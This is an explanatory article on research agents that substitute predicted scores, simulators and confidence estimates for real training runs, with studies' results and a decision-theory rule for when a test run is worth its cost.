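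The method works only if a model's stated confidence is informative, and in SciPredict it was not. The kernel forecasters had the same weakness, with confidence that differed from their accuracy by 40 to 62 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Flash produced a useful ranking of the kernels, the best of the four models, but its calibration was the worst, so a threshold on its confidence would have accepted many wrong forecasts.

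Training can repair this, depending on what it rewards. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model only for naming the right range, its confidence became a worse guide to its errors. Adding a reward based on the Brier score reversed the effect. The score is

Brier score = ½ × Σ (probability given to a range − 1 if it is the right range, otherwise 0)²

A lower score is better. A model that puts 100% on one range gets 0 if that range is right and 1 if it is wrong. If it puts 70% on one range and 30% on another, it gets 0.09 when the first is right and 0.49 when the second is. A model that is often wrong therefore scores better if it puts less than 100% on any one range.

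The researchers checked the confidence of these forecasts but didn't use it to skip measurements in a real search. Their search test instead proposed four times as many kernels as usual and measured the quarter that the trained model ranked highest. With the same number of measurements, it found a faster kernel than the ordinary search on three of six tasks and an equally fast one on a fourth. On the other two, its best kernels were about 5% and 7% slower.

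A small pilot run is a compromise between running the full experiment and skipping it. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first looks for an answer in its past experiments and runs a pilot only if they don't contain one.

### Shifting weight from estimates to scores

In the tree search of *I-MCTS*, every branch has a value that determines how soon the agent returns to it:

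value = α × estimated score + (1 − α) × measured score

α = γ / (number of visits + γ)

The researchers set γ to 0.2. Before the agent first visits a branch, the estimate's weight α is 1, so the branch's value is the estimate alone. The weight falls to 17% after one visit and below 4% after five. A wrong estimate can therefore keep the agent from trying a branch, but it does little harm once the agent has tried it.

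The researchers ran the search on six tabular datasets with and without the estimates. After five runs, the average score was 64.7 with estimates and 61.9 without. After ten, the scores were 66.8 and 66.2. The estimates mainly helped the search find good solutions earlier, which is useful to someone who can make only a few runs. The whole method used about 30% more tokens than SELA, which added about 1.5 US cents per dataset, a trivial amount next to the cost of training.

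### Training agents on predicted scores

Some researchers have replaced most or all runs with estimates while training an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Scoring an attempt normally requires running the program the agent wrote, which can take longer than writing it.

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained two small agents on Kaggle competitions and had an unchanged copy of the same model predict the scores. They then tested the agents with real runs on new competitions. The table gives the average percentage of human entries that each agent beat and the processor hours used to train it.

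| Scores used in training | Smaller agent | Hours | Larger agent | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Real | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Predicted, with about 10% also real | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Predicted scores alone gave about 70% of the improvement that real scores gave, for less than a third of the cost. According to the researchers' analysis, longer training wouldn't have closed the gap. After T steps, the distance to the best possible agent is at most

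ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

where B is the largest systematic error in the predicted scores and σ is the size of their random error. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the term with B² doesn't. If the predictor always overrates complicated programs, for instance, the agent will keep learning to write them.

The version in the last row uses real scores to correct the predicted ones. For about a tenth of the groups of attempts, the system obtains both scores and fits a curve that converts predictions into real scores. It also gives the real scores more weight when the predictions become less accurate. These corrections mattered more than the real scores themselves, since agents trained with the same real scores mixed in but no corrections reached only 13.5 and 16.8. The corrected version even did better than training on real scores alone, although the analysis only explains why it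 should do equally well.

The curve never decreases, so it can't swap two programs that the predictor has put in the wrong order. The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead runs a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the results to the predictor's records, which could in principle also correct the order.

*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) runs quick steps, such as inspecting a table, and simulates slow ones, such as training a network. This made training an agent about 14 times faster. On 21 competitions with three attempts each, the resulting agent scored 17.67, compared with 18.11 for an agent trained on real runs and 13.80 for the untrained model. It won medals in 9.5% of attempts, compared with 11.1% for the agent trained on real runs, a difference of one medal in 63 attempts.

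The simulator was much better at predicting whether code would run than at judging its quality. It was right 95% of the time about whether a piece of code would run, but only 51.8% of the time about which of two programs would score higher, which is hardly better than guessing. The agent may therefore have learned mostly to write code that works, which a small model needs to learn first. If so, a stronger agent that rarely writes broken code would gain less from such a simulator. A bad simulator can also make an agent worse. When Yang, Liu and Liu used DeepSeek 3.2 as the simulator without special training, the agent scored 10.86, below its score before training.

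Yang, Liu and Liu also used their simulator in place of runs inside three existing search agents, each with two language models. This made the searches roughly three to six times faster. Scores changed by at most about three points, rising in three of the six comparisons and falling in the other three. In both studies, the researchers still judged the finished agents by real competition scores.

### Confidence that outlasts accuracy

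A predictor that works at the start of a search may stop working later. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied public logs of agents that improve a program step by step, keeping each change that raises the program's score. In the first two rounds, 70% of changes helped, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, and the average gain was 0.3%.

Ji and Ding then gave language models pairs of proposed changes and asked which was better. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a verdict only if both answers agreed. The table compares pairs from the start of a search with pairs that came after at least three successful changes.

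| Stage and information | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | 76% | 82.8% |
| Late, without past results | 85% | 56.9% |
| Late, with the most similar past attempts | 77% | 83.5% |

Late in the search, the models gave more verdicts, though these were little better than guesses. The models were wrong on about 37% of all late pairs. Showing them a few similar past attempts, each marked as having worked or not, cut that share to about 13%. The full history was less useful, perhaps because the relevant attempts were hard to find in it. With it, 70.8% of verdicts were right.

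In live tests with 4,000 training runs, searches with this kind of memory ended with better results for the same number of runs. The tests covered a small language model, image classification and time-series forecasting. An error rate measured for calibration at the start of a search may not hold a few rounds later, and the agent's confidence won't reveal the change.

### When is a run worth its cost?

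A number that a report presents as a result always has to come from a run. In the many other cases, a user can apply a standard calculation from decision theory to decide whether to skip the run. None of these studies tested this calculation, but they provide most of the numbers it requires.

Suppose the user is about to start a long training run of ResNet-50, and the agent suggests a change to the recipe. The user can adopt the change untested, drop it, or first spend 15 hours on a test run. A test is worth something only if its result might change the decision. Its value depends on four quantities:

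- m, the predicted gain after correction, here 0.8 times the agent's figure
- e, the typical error of corrected predictions when the user compares them with single runs
- τ, the noise in the difference between two runs
- v, the hours of machine time that the user would give for one more point of accuracy

Some of the error e is only noise in the runs, which a test can't remove. The part that a test can resolve is

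u = e − τ²/e

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the test improves the expected outcome by

value = u × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], with z = |m| / u

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is its cumulative function. The user should run the test if v × value is more than its cost in hours.

For Opus 5.5, e was about 0.71 times the typical spread of real changes. Suppose this spread is 1 point and the user values a point at 200 hours (both figures are made up). Single ResNet-50 runs vary by about 0.1 points, so τ is 0.14 and u is 0.68.

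| Gain predicted by the agent | Corrected gain | Value of a test | In machine hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0.27 points | 54 | Test |
| 0.5 points | 0.4 | 0.12 points | 23 | Test |
| 1 point | 0.8 | 0.04 points | 8 | Adopt untested |
| 2 points | 1.6 | 0.002 points | Under 1 | Adopt untested |

A test is most useful when the agent predicts no effect, because the change is then as likely to help as to hurt. A test would rarely alter the user's decision to adopt a change with a large predicted gain or to drop one with a large predicted loss.

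Later in a search, the changes are smaller relative to the noise. If e falls to 0.17 points, u is only about 0.05, and even the most valuable test is worth about 4 hours, far less than the 15 it takes. Agents often ignore this. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes agents that tried to speed up the training of a language model. Rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most of their changes did, and in 194 of 324 follow-up experiments, they built on an improvement that wasn't real.

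The rule undervalues tests because it assumes a normal distribution. A few real changes are very large, and even a small chance of a big gain makes a test more valuable. The value of e also has to come from recent runs, because the models in Ji and Ding's study got worse quickly. A user who follows the rule should therefore still test some changes at random to provide those runs.

If the user adopts a change without testing it, its predicted gain is still an estimate after the long run. The run measures the new recipe's accuracy, but nobody has trained the network without the change for comparison.
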